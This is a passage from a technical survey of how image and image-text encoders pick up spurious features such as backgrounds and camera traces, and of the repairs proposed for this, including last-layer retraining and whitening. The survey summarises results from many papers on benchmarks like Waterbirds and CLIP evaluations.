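| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

The new layer removed more than 70% of the worst-group errors on the two image benchmarks, but only between a quarter and a third on text. It also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the average weights each group by its share of the training set, where the background is a useful clue.

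In a second test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds images without any conflicting examples. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on balanced groups reached 94.7% on the same grey-background images. So the first network had good features for recognising birds, although it mostly used the land or water background when there was one.

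These networks started from ImageNet weights, which may be where the bird features came from. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained small networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit always agreed with the label, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new classifier could still identify the bottom picture if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably if it was a car or a truck. When the digit disagreed with the label in 1% of the training images, a new classifier could identify all three kinds of picture almost as well as a network trained on the bottom halves alone.

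The features a network has already learned limit what a new last layer can do. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures with altered textures raised the share of its decisions based on shape from 21% to 34%. Training a whole network on those pictures raised the share to 81%.

### How much comes from ImageNet?

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same procedure to compare training methods. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with group DRO and 68.8% with ordinary training. With a new last layer on each network, it was 90.0% for group DRO and 91.1% for ordinary training, so group DRO's advantage had come almost entirely from its last layer.

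Izmailov and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights and a new last layer. It reached 88.2% without having been trained on Waterbirds, and 92.9% after training on it. A larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet that has many of the bird species as classes, reached 94.0% before training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of how well a method learns features, especially after large-scale pretraining.

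Networks that started from random weights did much worse than pretrained ones on Waterbirds and on satellite images, even with a new last layer. On CelebA the gap was much smaller. The finding that supervised networks learn the core feature despite a spurious correlation therefore depends partly on pretraining.

Two papers qualify the claim that retraining the last layer is enough. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found on medical data that the method can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can discard important attributes before its last layer. They train the new classifier on features selected from all the layers and report significant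 improvements in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. A feature missing from the final representation may therefore still be available in an earlier layer.

### Why a linear classifier prefers large features

The new last layer works because the balanced images show that the background does not determine the label. Without such images, a linear classifier tends to rely on whichever feature varies most in the representation.

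Suppose an encoder represents each photograph as two numbers, ±1 for the bird and ±5 for the background. All the labelled photographs show waterbirds on water, (1, 5), or landbirds on land, (−1, −5). The classifier multiplies the numbers by weights w_c and w_s, adds the results, and predicts "waterbird" if the score is positive.

Many pairs of weights classify these photographs correctly. On data that a linear rule can separate, logistic regression trained by gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Here it solves

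minimise w_c² + w_s², subject to w_c + 5w_s ≥ 1

The solution is w_c = 1/26 and w_s = 5/26. A waterbird on water gets a score of 1/26 + 25/26 = 1, almost all of it from the background. A waterbird on land gets 1/26 − 25/26 ≈ −0.92, so the classifier labels it a landbird with nearly full confidence. The background feature's size counts twice because it increases the feature's weight and is then multiplied by that weight.

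Rescaling both features to size 1 would make both weights 1/2, and a waterbird on land would score exactly 0. This would remove the preference for the background but not create one for the bird, because the bird matches the background in every labelled photograph.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, give the general rule. Take the representation's main directions of variation, which are uncorrelated with each other, and let λₖ be the variance along direction k. If vₖ is the weight the direction would have after rescaling to a variance of 1, the quantity that the max-margin classifier minimises is

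Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ

A direction with a variance of 25 can therefore contribute as much to the score as one with a variance of 1, with a squared weight one twenty-fifth as large. The usual penalty on squared weights also favors the higher-variance direction, so the effect extends to data that a linear rule cannot separate.

### Fitting the exceptions with noise

The classifier can memorise the few conflicting examples instead of learning from them to rely on the bird. It can do this because a real representation has hundreds or thousands of numbers, many of which differ between images for reasons unrelated to the label.

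Artificial data used by Holstege and colleagues make it possible to estimate how little weight this requires. There are 1,000 training examples, with a core feature of size 1 and a spurious feature of size 5, as above. Each example also has a random noise vector of length about 20. If the classifier uses only the core feature, it needs a weight of 1, so its sum of squared weights is 1. If it instead gives the spurious feature a weight of 1/5, it classifies all the ordinary examples correctly with a sum of 0.04. Each conflicting example then scores −1 and needs another 2 points. With many noise coordinates, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly at right angles, so the classifier can add those points for one example without affecting the others much. This takes a weight vector of length 2/20, which adds only 0.01 to the sum of squared weights.

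With ten conflicting examples, relying on the spurious feature and memorising the exceptions takes a squared weight norm of 0.14, far less than the 1 needed to use the core feature. With 100, it takes 1.04, so the two options are about equal. The classifier with the smallest norm combines them. It gets every training example right in both cases, but if the noise vectors are exactly at right angles, its average score on a new conflicting example is −0.73 with ten conflicting training examples and 0.07 with 100. The same mechanism may help explain why the network of Sagawa and colleagues classified all 56 waterbirds on land correctly in training but did poorly on new ones.

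### Whitening

Holstege and colleagues propose to remove the preference for large features by whitening the representations before fitting the classifier. The encoder stays as it is, unlike in the spectral regularisation of Ghanooni and colleagues. Whitening has three steps:

1. Subtract the average representation.
2. Rotate the coordinates so that they follow the main directions of variation and are uncorrelated.
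3. Divide each new coordinate by its standard deviation.

Whitening requires no extra labels or knowledge of the spurious feature, but it does need a good estimate of the covariance matrix, which contains the variances and correlations of the representation's coordinates. With few images and many coordinates, some estimated variances are close to zero by chance, and dividing by them greatly magnifies noise. Holstege and colleagues therefore use an estimator by Ledoit and Wolf that keeps the estimated directions but adjusts the variance along each one. This estimator made a large difference on the artificial data when there were about as many noise coordinates as examples. On the real benchmarks, its improvement over the plain estimate was not statistically significant.

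They also derive a formula for the classifier's weights after whitening, for large datasets with more noise coordinates than examples. It assumes that the core and spurious features are equally reliable, each with a small random error. With an error of 0.1, as in their simulation, the formula gives the following average contributions to the score of an ordinary example:

| Conflicting examples in training | From the core feature | From the spurious feature | Score of a new conflicting example |
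|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| 0.1% | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Approaching 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Whitening can work very well with a few conflicting examples, but without any it produces at best a tie between the background and the bird. In the two-number example it does not produce even a tie, because all the photographs lie on a single line. Whitening only stretches or shrinks that line, so the classifier still gives the background five times the weight of the bird.

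The result also depends on the assumption that both features are equally reliable. If the random error of the core feature is 1 instead of 0.1, the same calculation with 10% conflicting examples gives a weight of 0.27 to the core feature and 0.58 to the spurious one. A new conflicting example then scores −0.31 on average. Whitening equalizes the size of the features but not their reliability, and an encoder may well detect water more reliably than the type of bird.

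On real data, Holstege and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and the language model BERT on MultiNLI, then fitted a new linear classifier on each representation. They gave the classes equal weight but did not balance the groups. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but the difference on MultiNLI was not significant. Results with two newer networks were similar.

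Standardising each coordinate separately is a common step before fitting a classifier, but on Waterbirds it was about ten points worse than leaving the coordinates unchanged. It does not remove correlations between coordinates, so a feature spread over many coordinates can still dominate.

Whitening also improved deep feature reweighting on Waterbirds, so it can still help when the classifier is retrained on a balanced set. Combining it with NeuronTune, which removes the coordinates that seem to cause errors, lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words, the spurious feature in MultiNLI, may not be a simple feature. They acknowledge that their method assumes that high-variance features are spurious, which would be wrong for a habitat-mapping team that needs the background.

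None of this directly tests a frozen contrastive encoder, because all the networks were trained further on the benchmark's labels, including a transformer that DINO had pretrained without labels. The derivation does not depend on how the encoder was trained, so whitening may well help contrastive encoders that represent the core feature with small variance.

### Balanced classes are not balanced groups

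Developers who lack group labels often balance the classes instead, and their choice of method can matter a great deal. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, compared several methods while training whole supervised networks. Discarding images from the larger class until the classes were equal lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1, so this method would keep only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. The same method helped on CelebA because all the blond men are in the smaller class, so none were discarded.

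Showing the smaller class more often, or giving it more weight in the loss, raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA at first. With longer training, that accuracy fell until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfitted to the few blond men, who appeared again and again. Two experiments that both report a "balanced" classifier may therefore not be comparable.

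### Do contrastive encoders keep more?

There are plausible arguments for both kinds of training. A supervised network can stop learning once it has a feature that predicts the label, so it may never learn to recognise the bird if the water is always there. A contrastive encoder has to tell individual photographs apart, so it may need features of both the bird and the water. On the other hand, the supervised loss penalises a network for relying on the water when the background conflicts with the label, and the contrastive loss has no such penalty.

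Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, studied a related problem, in which some classes are rare. They trained supervised networks, MoCo-v2 and SimSiam on balanced and imbalanced versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, keeping the number of images the same for both versions of each dataset. In every setting, imbalance reduced accuracy less for MoCo-v2 and SimSiam, which don't use labels, than for the supervised networks. But the supervised networks were more accurate on the original classes when the training set was reasonably large.

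In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained networks on images from five common and five rare classes. The left half of each common image determined its label, and the right half came from a random photograph. Each rare class had only ten images, in which the left half was blank and the right half determined the label. After training, the researchers froze the encoders and fitted a classifier on 25,000 new images of the rare classes. Accuracy was 70.1% with SimCLR and 44.3% with supervised training, because the supervised network had learned little from the right halves of the common images.

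Their theoretical explanation uses a similar example with linear models. They prove that the unsupervised encoder learns a feature that does not help separate the common classes, while the supervised one nearly ignores it. But the unsupervised encoder learns this feature because the proof assumes it has a large variance, and an encoder would learn a highly varied background for the same reason. The result supports the claim that contrastive encoders learn more than the labels require, but not the claim that they avoid spurious features.

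### When the correlation is perfect

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, tested spurious correlations directly with two datasets. In the first, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and during training 0 always came with a car and 1 with a plane. In the second, each of three shapes always had its own colour during training. They froze each encoder and fitted one linear classifier on data with the correlation and another on data without it. The table shows percentage accuracy on new images in which the features were independent.

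| Encoder | Photograph: correlated classifier data | Photograph: independent classifier data | Shape: correlated classifier data | Shape: independent classifier data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised | 50.7 | 51.5 | 33.3 | 44.0 |
| SimCLR | 50.3 | 85.8 | 33.3 | 87.8 |
| SimSiam | 52.2 | 87.8 | 33.6 | 69.2 |
| BYOL | 51.6 | 84.8 | 33.2 | 91.1 |

Chance accuracy is 50% for the photographs and about 33% for the shapes. With a classifier trained on correlated data, all four encoders look equally bad. The difference between them shows up only with a classifier trained on data without the correlation. The supervised encoder had mostly lost the harder feature, while the other three still contained it but the first classifier had not used it.

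The supervised result agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues, whose networks also lost the information that distinguishes cars from trucks when a digit predicted the label perfectly. In both papers the problem is much smaller with weaker correlations. When the correlation between shape and colour was 0.5 or zero, supervised training did as well as the methods without labels. Most real datasets contain a few conflicting examples, so tests with a perfect correlation probably overstate the usual advantage of contrastive training.

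SimCLR's success here seems to contradict the experiments in which it failed to encode the photograph when an easier feature was present. Shi and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Robinson and colleagues to the classifier, because only Shi's group corrected for its bias. Classifier bias cannot explain the random-bits experiment by Chen, Luo and Li, in which the encoder failed to encode the photographs even though the bits gave the classifier no false clue. The layout of the images may matter more, because a random crop can remove much of a digit beside a photograph but could not remove the random bits.

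### Tissue scans and satellite images

Shi and colleagues also used two datasets with realistic shifts. Camelyon17 contains tissue scans from several hospitals, and the task is to detect breast cancer. FMoW contains satellite images from different parts of the world, and the task is to identify the type of building or land use. Shi and colleagues made harder versions of both datasets by choosing training images so that the hospital or region was correlated with the label. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the shifted test data, with the classifier fitted on a small amount of similar data. The last column averages the results for SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL.

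| Training data | Supervised | Without labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Camelyon17, original | 86.8 | 89.8 |
| Camelyon17, correlation 0.5 | 81.5 | 85.7 |
| Camelyon17, correlation 1 | 73.4 | 80.9 |
| FMoW worst region, original | 35.6 | 29.6 |
| FMoW worst region, correlation 0.5 | 32.3 | 30.0 |
| FMoW worst region, correlation 1 | 25.7 | 26.9 |

The stronger the correlation, the better the methods without labels do compared with supervised training. But most of the differences are modest, and the results on Camelyon17 vary a lot between runs. With a perfect correlation on that dataset, BYOL averaged 74.8%, hardly better than supervised training, while SimCLR averaged 85.8%.

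Shi and colleagues put more emphasis on how much accuracy drops under the shift. On the original FMoW data, it dropped by 37.7 points with supervised training and by 9.1 points without labels. These figures imply that the supervised network started at about 73% and the networks trained without labels at about 39%. The supervised network was more accurate both before and after the shift, so its larger drop is a poor reason to choose a network trained without labels.

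A more recent comparison favours supervised training. Van Assel and colleagues trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR's augmentations and measured accuracy on images with increasing amounts of fog, frost and other corruption. Under fog and frost, supervised accuracy stayed fairly stable, while SimCLR's could fall by half, from about 80% to 40%. The corruption was not a spurious clue to the class, so this is a different kind of robustness. But the result fits their theoretical argument that an encoder trained without labels depends heavily on augmentations that match the irrelevant variation in the data.

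### Starting from scratch or from ImageNet

Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that contrastive encoders are worse off than supervised networks in one important respect, because a balanced linear classifier has worked on supervised networks but did not fix the contrastive encoders they trained from scratch. Their own supervised networks also mostly outperformed SimSiam, although SimSiam with LateTVG did better on CelebA.

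The contrast with earlier work is not a fair test of contrastive training, because the successful repairs on Waterbirds and CelebA used networks that started from ImageNet weights. Izmailov and colleagues found that supervised networks that start from random weights also do poorly on Waterbirds after the repair. Part of the difference Hamidieh and colleagues describe therefore comes from pretraining.

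Izmailov and colleagues made a better-matched comparison. They pretrained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with supervised learning, SimCLR, Barlow Twins or DINO, then trained each network further on four datasets with spurious correlations and replaced its last layer. Supervised pretraining gave the best results, but the other methods were close behind, and all four did far better than starting from random weights on Waterbirds and the satellite images. For a developer who plans to fine-tune, a large and varied set of pretraining images seems to matter much more than the choice between contrastive and supervised pretraining. Since every network had further training with labels, some features may have been added at that stage, so the results don't show how much that choice matters when the encoder stays frozen.

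## When pairs come from the data: captions and search queries

An image–text encoder such as CLIP learns from photographs and the captions people wrote for them, so developers don't decide what the two halves of a positive pair have in common. Two crops of a duck photograph share the water because both show it. The caption "mallard drake" doesn't mention water, but a photograph with that caption is more likely to show water than a photograph chosen at random.

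Suppose 90% of photographs with duck captions show water, compared with 20% of all photographs. A photograph with water is then 4.5 times as likely as a random one to have a duck caption. An encoder that has not yet learned to recognise ducks can lower its loss by detecting water, even if no caption mentions it.

Augmentations offer little protection here because the correlation comes from how people photograph and caption ducks, which recolouring an image does not change. An augmentation could remove the water, but someone would first have to know that the water was the problem.

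### Identifiers planted in both halves

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues adapted the random-bits experiment to captions in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. They laid a number in handwritten digits over each photograph and added the same number to the end of its captions. The photographs came from Flickr30k and MS-COCO, which have five captions per image. They fine-tuned CLIP and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch on these pairs, then tested how well each matched images to captions.

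When every photograph had its own number, CLIP and VSE++ both matched the test items perfectly as long as those items carried numbers too. Without the numbers, VSE++ scored almost zero, and CLIP did worse than it had before fine-tuning.

The controls are convincing. Putting the numbers only on the photographs or only in the captions did not lower CLIP's scores and lowered VSE++'s only slightly, so the digits were not covering anything important. Giving every pair the same number did not lower CLIP's scores either. When the numbers came from a limited range, scores fell more as the range grew, as had happened with random bits.

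Bleeker and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning CLIP suppressed features it already had. But their test ranks items by similarity, so it cannot distinguish features CLIP lost from features CLIP still encoded but no longer relied on.

They tried two remedies, latent target decoding and implicit feature modification. Latent target decoding adds a reconstruction task, in which a second network must use the caption's representation to predict the vector that a separate, already trained sentence encoder gives the same caption. A caption encoder that kept only the number would fail at this. The table shows the percentage of photographs for which a model ranked a correct caption first when the test items had no numbers.

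| Model and data | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With latent target decoding | With implicit feature modification |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 86.9 | 57.2 | 64.0 | 73.8 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 63.8 | 13.6 | 18.9 | 23.4 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 52.6 | 0.1 | 24.7 | 0.0 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 42.2 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

Implicit feature modification worked better for CLIP but did nothing for VSE++, probably because a pretrained encoder has other features to use when the method makes the number less useful, while an encoder trained from scratch has none. Latent target decoding recovered nearly half of the lost accuracy for VSE++ on Flickr30k but less than a tenth on MS-COCO.

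The same researchers also present a theorem that contrastive training can never produce an image representation containing everything the image's captions mention. If one caption says the car is red and another says it is on a street, training on the first supposedly removes the street. InfoNCE alone does not imply this, because training uses all the captions in turn, and an encoder that records both details can match both captions better. The theorem holds only if the encoder discards whatever the current caption doesn't need, which is roughly what the experiments set out to test.

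### Traces of the camera

Photographs carry faint marks of the camera and software that produced them. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for these marks in 47 trained encoders. They re-saved ImageNet photographs with one of six JPEG compression settings, most of them indistinguishable to the eye, and trained linear probes to identify the setting. Probes on image–text encoders could identify it more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

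To test for traces of the camera itself, the researchers covered the middle 95% of each photograph, leaving almost none of its content visible. Every image–text encoder still picked the right manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. Encoders trained without text or labels were generally the worst at identifying how an image had been processed.

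The traces also affect search results. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner among other pictures. An encoder could be nearly perfect when the other pictures came from the same type of camera as the partner, but fall below 85% when they came from the same type as the query. Image–text encoders were the most affected.

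These encoders usually train with little augmentation, which may be part of the cause. When the researchers added colour changes, blur and greyscale conversion to the training of CLIP-style encoders, the traces of processing fell greatly and those of the camera fell less consistently. But SigLIP, another image–text encoder trained without heavy augmentation, retains less information about JPEG settings than some other encoders, so the lack of augmentation cannot be the whole explanation.

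Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, propose that the encoders learn these traces because the traces help predict the caption. They used a version of LAION, a public collection of billions of captioned web images, in which about 40 million images still carry a record of the camera's settings. The researchers sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found that the settings differ between topics. For example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and exposure times differ between photographs of birds and photographs of kitchens.

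To test whether this correlation matters, they drew three sets of 6.4 million images from LAION and trained an encoder on each with CLIP's loss. They measured the association between topics and camera data with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

- The baseline set was a random sample, with an association of 0.255.
- For the stronger set, they took each combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity and kept only images from its 40 most common topics. This raised the association to 0.396.
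- For the weaker set, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered it to 0.166.

Sensitivity was the difference in search accuracy between the two choices of distractors, measured on the paired photographs. The encoder trained on the stronger set was consistently the most sensitive, and the one trained on the weaker set tended to be the least. Accuracy at recognising what a photograph showed was highest with the weaker set and lowest with the stronger set. Two other network architectures produced similar results. Linear probes for the camera data were less conclusive, so the correlation seems to have had a clearer effect on how much the encoders relied on the traces than on how much of the traces they recorded.

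This is good evidence about cause, because the researchers changed the correlation while keeping the loss and the number of images the same. The recognition result is harder to interpret because the three sets contain different photographs, and restricting each camera setting to 40 topics may also reduce the variety within a topic.

Stojnić and colleagues also ran an experiment with ImageNet labels instead of captions. They gave each class its own JPEG setting and varied how many of its images had that setting. A stronger correlation made the networks more sensitive to JPEG compression, but also to resizing and to the make of the camera. The networks had apparently learned to respond to faint pixel patterns in general.

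### Removing the traces

Since the traces are faint, an augmentation can damage them without hiding the subject of the photograph. Stojnić and colleagues added colour changes, blur and greyscale conversion to the training of an ImageNet classifier. They also tried a repair for finished encoders, which adds one linear layer after the encoder and trains it in alternating steps:

1. A classifier learns to identify the JPEG setting from the layer's output.
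2. The layer learns to make that classifier guess evenly among the settings. It also pushes apart images with the same setting, while a third term in the loss keeps each output close to the original representation.

The table shows the results for the ImageNet classifier. "Distraction" is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between cases where the trace points to the right answer and cases where it points to a wrong one.

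| Repair | JPEG setting identified | Manufacturer identified | Distraction by JPEG | Distraction by camera type | Object accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 37.3% | 23.8% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Augmentation | 30.7% | 21.4% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 19.4% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

The added layer was trained only on JPEG settings, but it also reduced distraction by the camera. The two repairs together lowered object accuracy by 1.7 points here, so the abstract slightly overstates the result when it claims no loss of performance. On released encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP, the added layer reduced sensitivity while object accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. It also often improved accuracy on drawings, sketches and corrupted photographs, especially for the encoders that had been most sensitive. For less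 sensitive encoders such as DINOv2, it sometimes made results worse.

Some users would not want this repair, because the traces are the core feature for detecting computer-generated images. Networks trained with strong JPEG correlations were better at this task, presumably because they used faint pixel patterns.

### The case that captions help

Colour changes and blur will not remove a lake from the background of an image. Researchers disagree about whether training on captions makes an encoder more or less dependent on visible features such as backgrounds.

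CLIP's zero-shot classifier compares an image with a written prompt for each class and needs no labelled examples. When test images differ from the training data, it does better than supervised networks that are equally accurate on ordinary images. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, credited this to the diversity of CLIP's training images. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue that the loss and the captions also contribute, and set out to prove it.

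In their first model, most photographs of cows show grass. Each photograph has two features:

- The core feature averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, but varies with a standard deviation of 1, because cows differ in shape and colour.
- The spurious feature is almost exactly +1 or −1, because grass looks much the same everywhere, and it nearly always matches the class in training.

The captions describe both features in full. Let z stand for the features of an image and z′ for those of a text. With linear encoders, their similarity comes to roughly

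zᵀCz′

where C records how strongly each image feature goes with each caption feature in the training data. In this example C has a 2 for core with core and a 1 for core with spurious. The prompt for the first class describes a typical member of the class and no particular background, so its features are (1, 0), and an image's score for that class is

2 × core + 1 × spurious

For a cow away from grass, the spurious feature is −1, so the classifier is right whenever the core feature is above 0.5, which happens 69% of the time. For a cow on grass, it is right 93% of the time, so its average accuracy is 81% if the two cases are equally common. Using the core feature alone would give 84%. A supervised linear classifier trained on the same images gets at most 67% on average and at most 33% on the conflicting examples.

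Training doesn't reward a supervised network for telling two cows apart, but a contrastive encoder has to match each photograph of a cow with its own caption rather than another cow's. This gives extra weight to features that vary between photographs of cows.

The result depends on how detailed the captions are and how strong the features are. If the captions contained only "cow" and "grass", with no description of the animal, the core weight would fall from 2 to 1, and accuracy on cows away from grass would fall to 50%. If the captions did describe the animal but the spurious feature were twice as strong (±2), that accuracy would be only 16%.

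The second model concerns features that several classes share. If all the photographs labelled "tree" show green leaves, a supervised network may treat green as part of being a tree. A network trained on captions can learn that trees need not be green from a photograph of a wolf in front of a bare tree, if the caption mentions the tree. Xue and colleagues give an example in which the spurious feature is ten times as strong as the core feature, and features that appear outside their own class have a third of their usual strength. Supervised accuracy is then at most 60%. The image–text classifier reaches 100%, but by their formula only if there are more than 3,584 classes. With twice that many, captions must mention each incidental feature at least about half the time, or its accuracy is at most 50%.

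Their experimental results go in the direction the theory predicts. They trained small networks on top of frozen encoders, using MS-COCO and another captioned collection, and tested them on six altered versions of ImageNet. The contrastive models lost less accuracy than supervised ones, and this advantage shrank when class labels replaced the captions. In a separate test with encoders trained from scratch, leaving out comparisons between images and captions of the same class also reduced robustness. But the contrastive models were less accurate on ordinary images to begin with, so both kinds of model were about equally accurate on the altered ones.

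### Animals in unusual places

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, take the opposite view. They point out that most robustness tests target the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet, which may make CLIP look more robust than it is. Their test, CounterAnimal, contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature-recording app iNaturalist. According to *SwordBench* (2026), they filtered the photographs by hand for quality and clear labels. One part of the test shows animals in their usual surroundings, and the other shows them against plausible but unusual backgrounds.

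CLIP models with different architectures and training data all did worse on the unusual backgrounds, while the effect on ImageNet networks was limited. Larger models and better training data reduced the gap. Wang and colleagues also argue theoretically that CLIP's objective offers no additional robustness.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) report in *Concept Regions Matter* that one version of CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the photographs with usual backgrounds and 46.6% of those with unusual ones, a gap of 14.5 points. They doubt that the backgrounds explain the gap. Their method groups similar patches of an image, blocks the encoder from using each group in turn, and measures how far the similarity to the predicted class falls. It attributed only 6.2% of the errors in the first set and 7.3% in the second to the background. Those errors make up about 2.0% and 3.4% of the photographs in their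 respective sets, so they account for only 1.4 points of the gap. In most of the other errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

This probably understates the role of the background. Suppose CLIP recognises a polar bear partly by the snow. It might misclassify a polar bear on grass as a brown bear. The method would attribute this error to the bear and count it as a confusion between similar animals, although the missing snow caused it.

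Agarwal and colleagues provide evidence for this themselves. They took 50 photographs of each of 33 kinds of object and used an image editor to place every object in 20 different scenes. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, but by more than 50 for some kinds of object and hardly at all for others. The editor may also have altered the objects, which could explain part of the drop.

In a different check, *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) removed the background with masks and found that the CounterAnimal gap stayed nearly unchanged for some CLIP models, at about 10 points for one and 6 for another. For these models, the unusual photographs must be harder for reasons other than the background, such as the animal's pose or size.

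Waterbirds avoids that problem because it places the same birds on different backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. CLIP had never trained on these pasted images, so it must have learned the link between birds and backgrounds from its web data.

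### Do the two positions conflict?

These papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Xue and colleagues claim that image–text training depends less on spurious features than supervised training does, and their own model still gets nearly a third of the conflicting examples wrong. Evidence that CLIP uses backgrounds is consistent with their claim.

The apparent contradiction in the comparison with ImageNet networks depends heavily on the choice of test images. According to Agarwal and colleagues, CounterAnimal was divided into its two parts based on CLIP's own accuracy. Photographs on which CLIP fails tend to make other networks look good, and the same bias favors CLIP when photographs are chosen for the failures of ImageNet networks. Neither kind of test can show which training method is more robust in general.

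The main disagreement is about whether the contrastive loss helps against spurious correlations. Xue and colleagues prove that it does, while Wang and colleagues argue that it doesn't. The proof requires captions that describe variation within a class, such as how one cow differs from another, or details of the background, such as the bare tree behind a wolf. When captions only name the class, the loss gives no advantage, and the two papers agree. Many web captions are probably closer to a class name than to a full description, but neither paper settles how detailed captions must be in practice.

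The way people use the encoder also matters. *From What to How* (2025) tested several versions of CLIP on images that contain only a spurious cue for a class. Zero-shot classifiers were less susceptible to these cues than linear classifiers, as Xue and colleagues would predict, since a linear classifier learns from labels. But the zero-shot classifiers did much worse with ambiguous prompts, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine, and with text inside images.

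### Repairs during fine-tuning

A developer who fine-tunes CLIP for one task can use labels from that task. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) uses language to describe the spurious feature. Its contrastive loss separates the class from the feature that goes with it, for example by moving images of waterbirds away from the representation of a water background. The method requires someone to identify the feature and label it in the training images.

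You, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, try to manage without group labels. They freeze everything in the image encoder except its last layer, the projection, and proceed as follows:

1. Train the projection in the ordinary way on the class labels.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies. If the model relies on the background, many of these will be conflicting examples.
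3. Train the projection again with a contrastive loss. This pulls each collected image towards correctly classified images of its class and towards a running average of that class, and pushes it away from randomly chosen images of other classes.
4. At the same time, pull together images of the same class throughout the training set, so that the projection does not overfit to the few collected images.

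The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent for CLIP with a transformer image encoder. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays. The figures for all the methods come from You and colleagues. For Yang's method, the table gives the better of two versions.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | You's method, no group labels | Yang's method, group labels | New last layer, group labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
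| Waterbirds | 57.9 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 89.7 |
| CelebA | 23.3 | 84.8 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
| CheXpert | 14.1 | 64.1 | 66.3 | 68.1 |
| MetaShift | 89.2 | 93.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Doing without group labels lowers the score by only a few points here. This shows that the frozen part of CLIP still contained the information about the birds, and that ordinary training had given it too little weight. When group labels are available, the special loss does little better than retraining the last layer.

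The method was less successful with a convolutional CLIP. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 45.6% to 76.9%, but average accuracy fell from 94.1% to 77.6%. The second step also assumes that mistakes reveal the shortcut, but in a messy dataset many mistakes may come from wrong labels or blurred pictures.

### Repairs with text alone

Image–text encoders place words and pictures in the same space, so a developer can describe an unwanted feature in words without showing any examples of it. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) introduced RoboShot, which uses a language model to list features that might mislead a classifier for the task and features that would help. RoboShot then encodes pairs of descriptions, such as "a water background" and "a land background", and takes the difference between the two encodings as the feature's direction.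 It removes the harmful directions from each image's representation with the same subtraction as in the erasure test, and strengthens the helpful ones.

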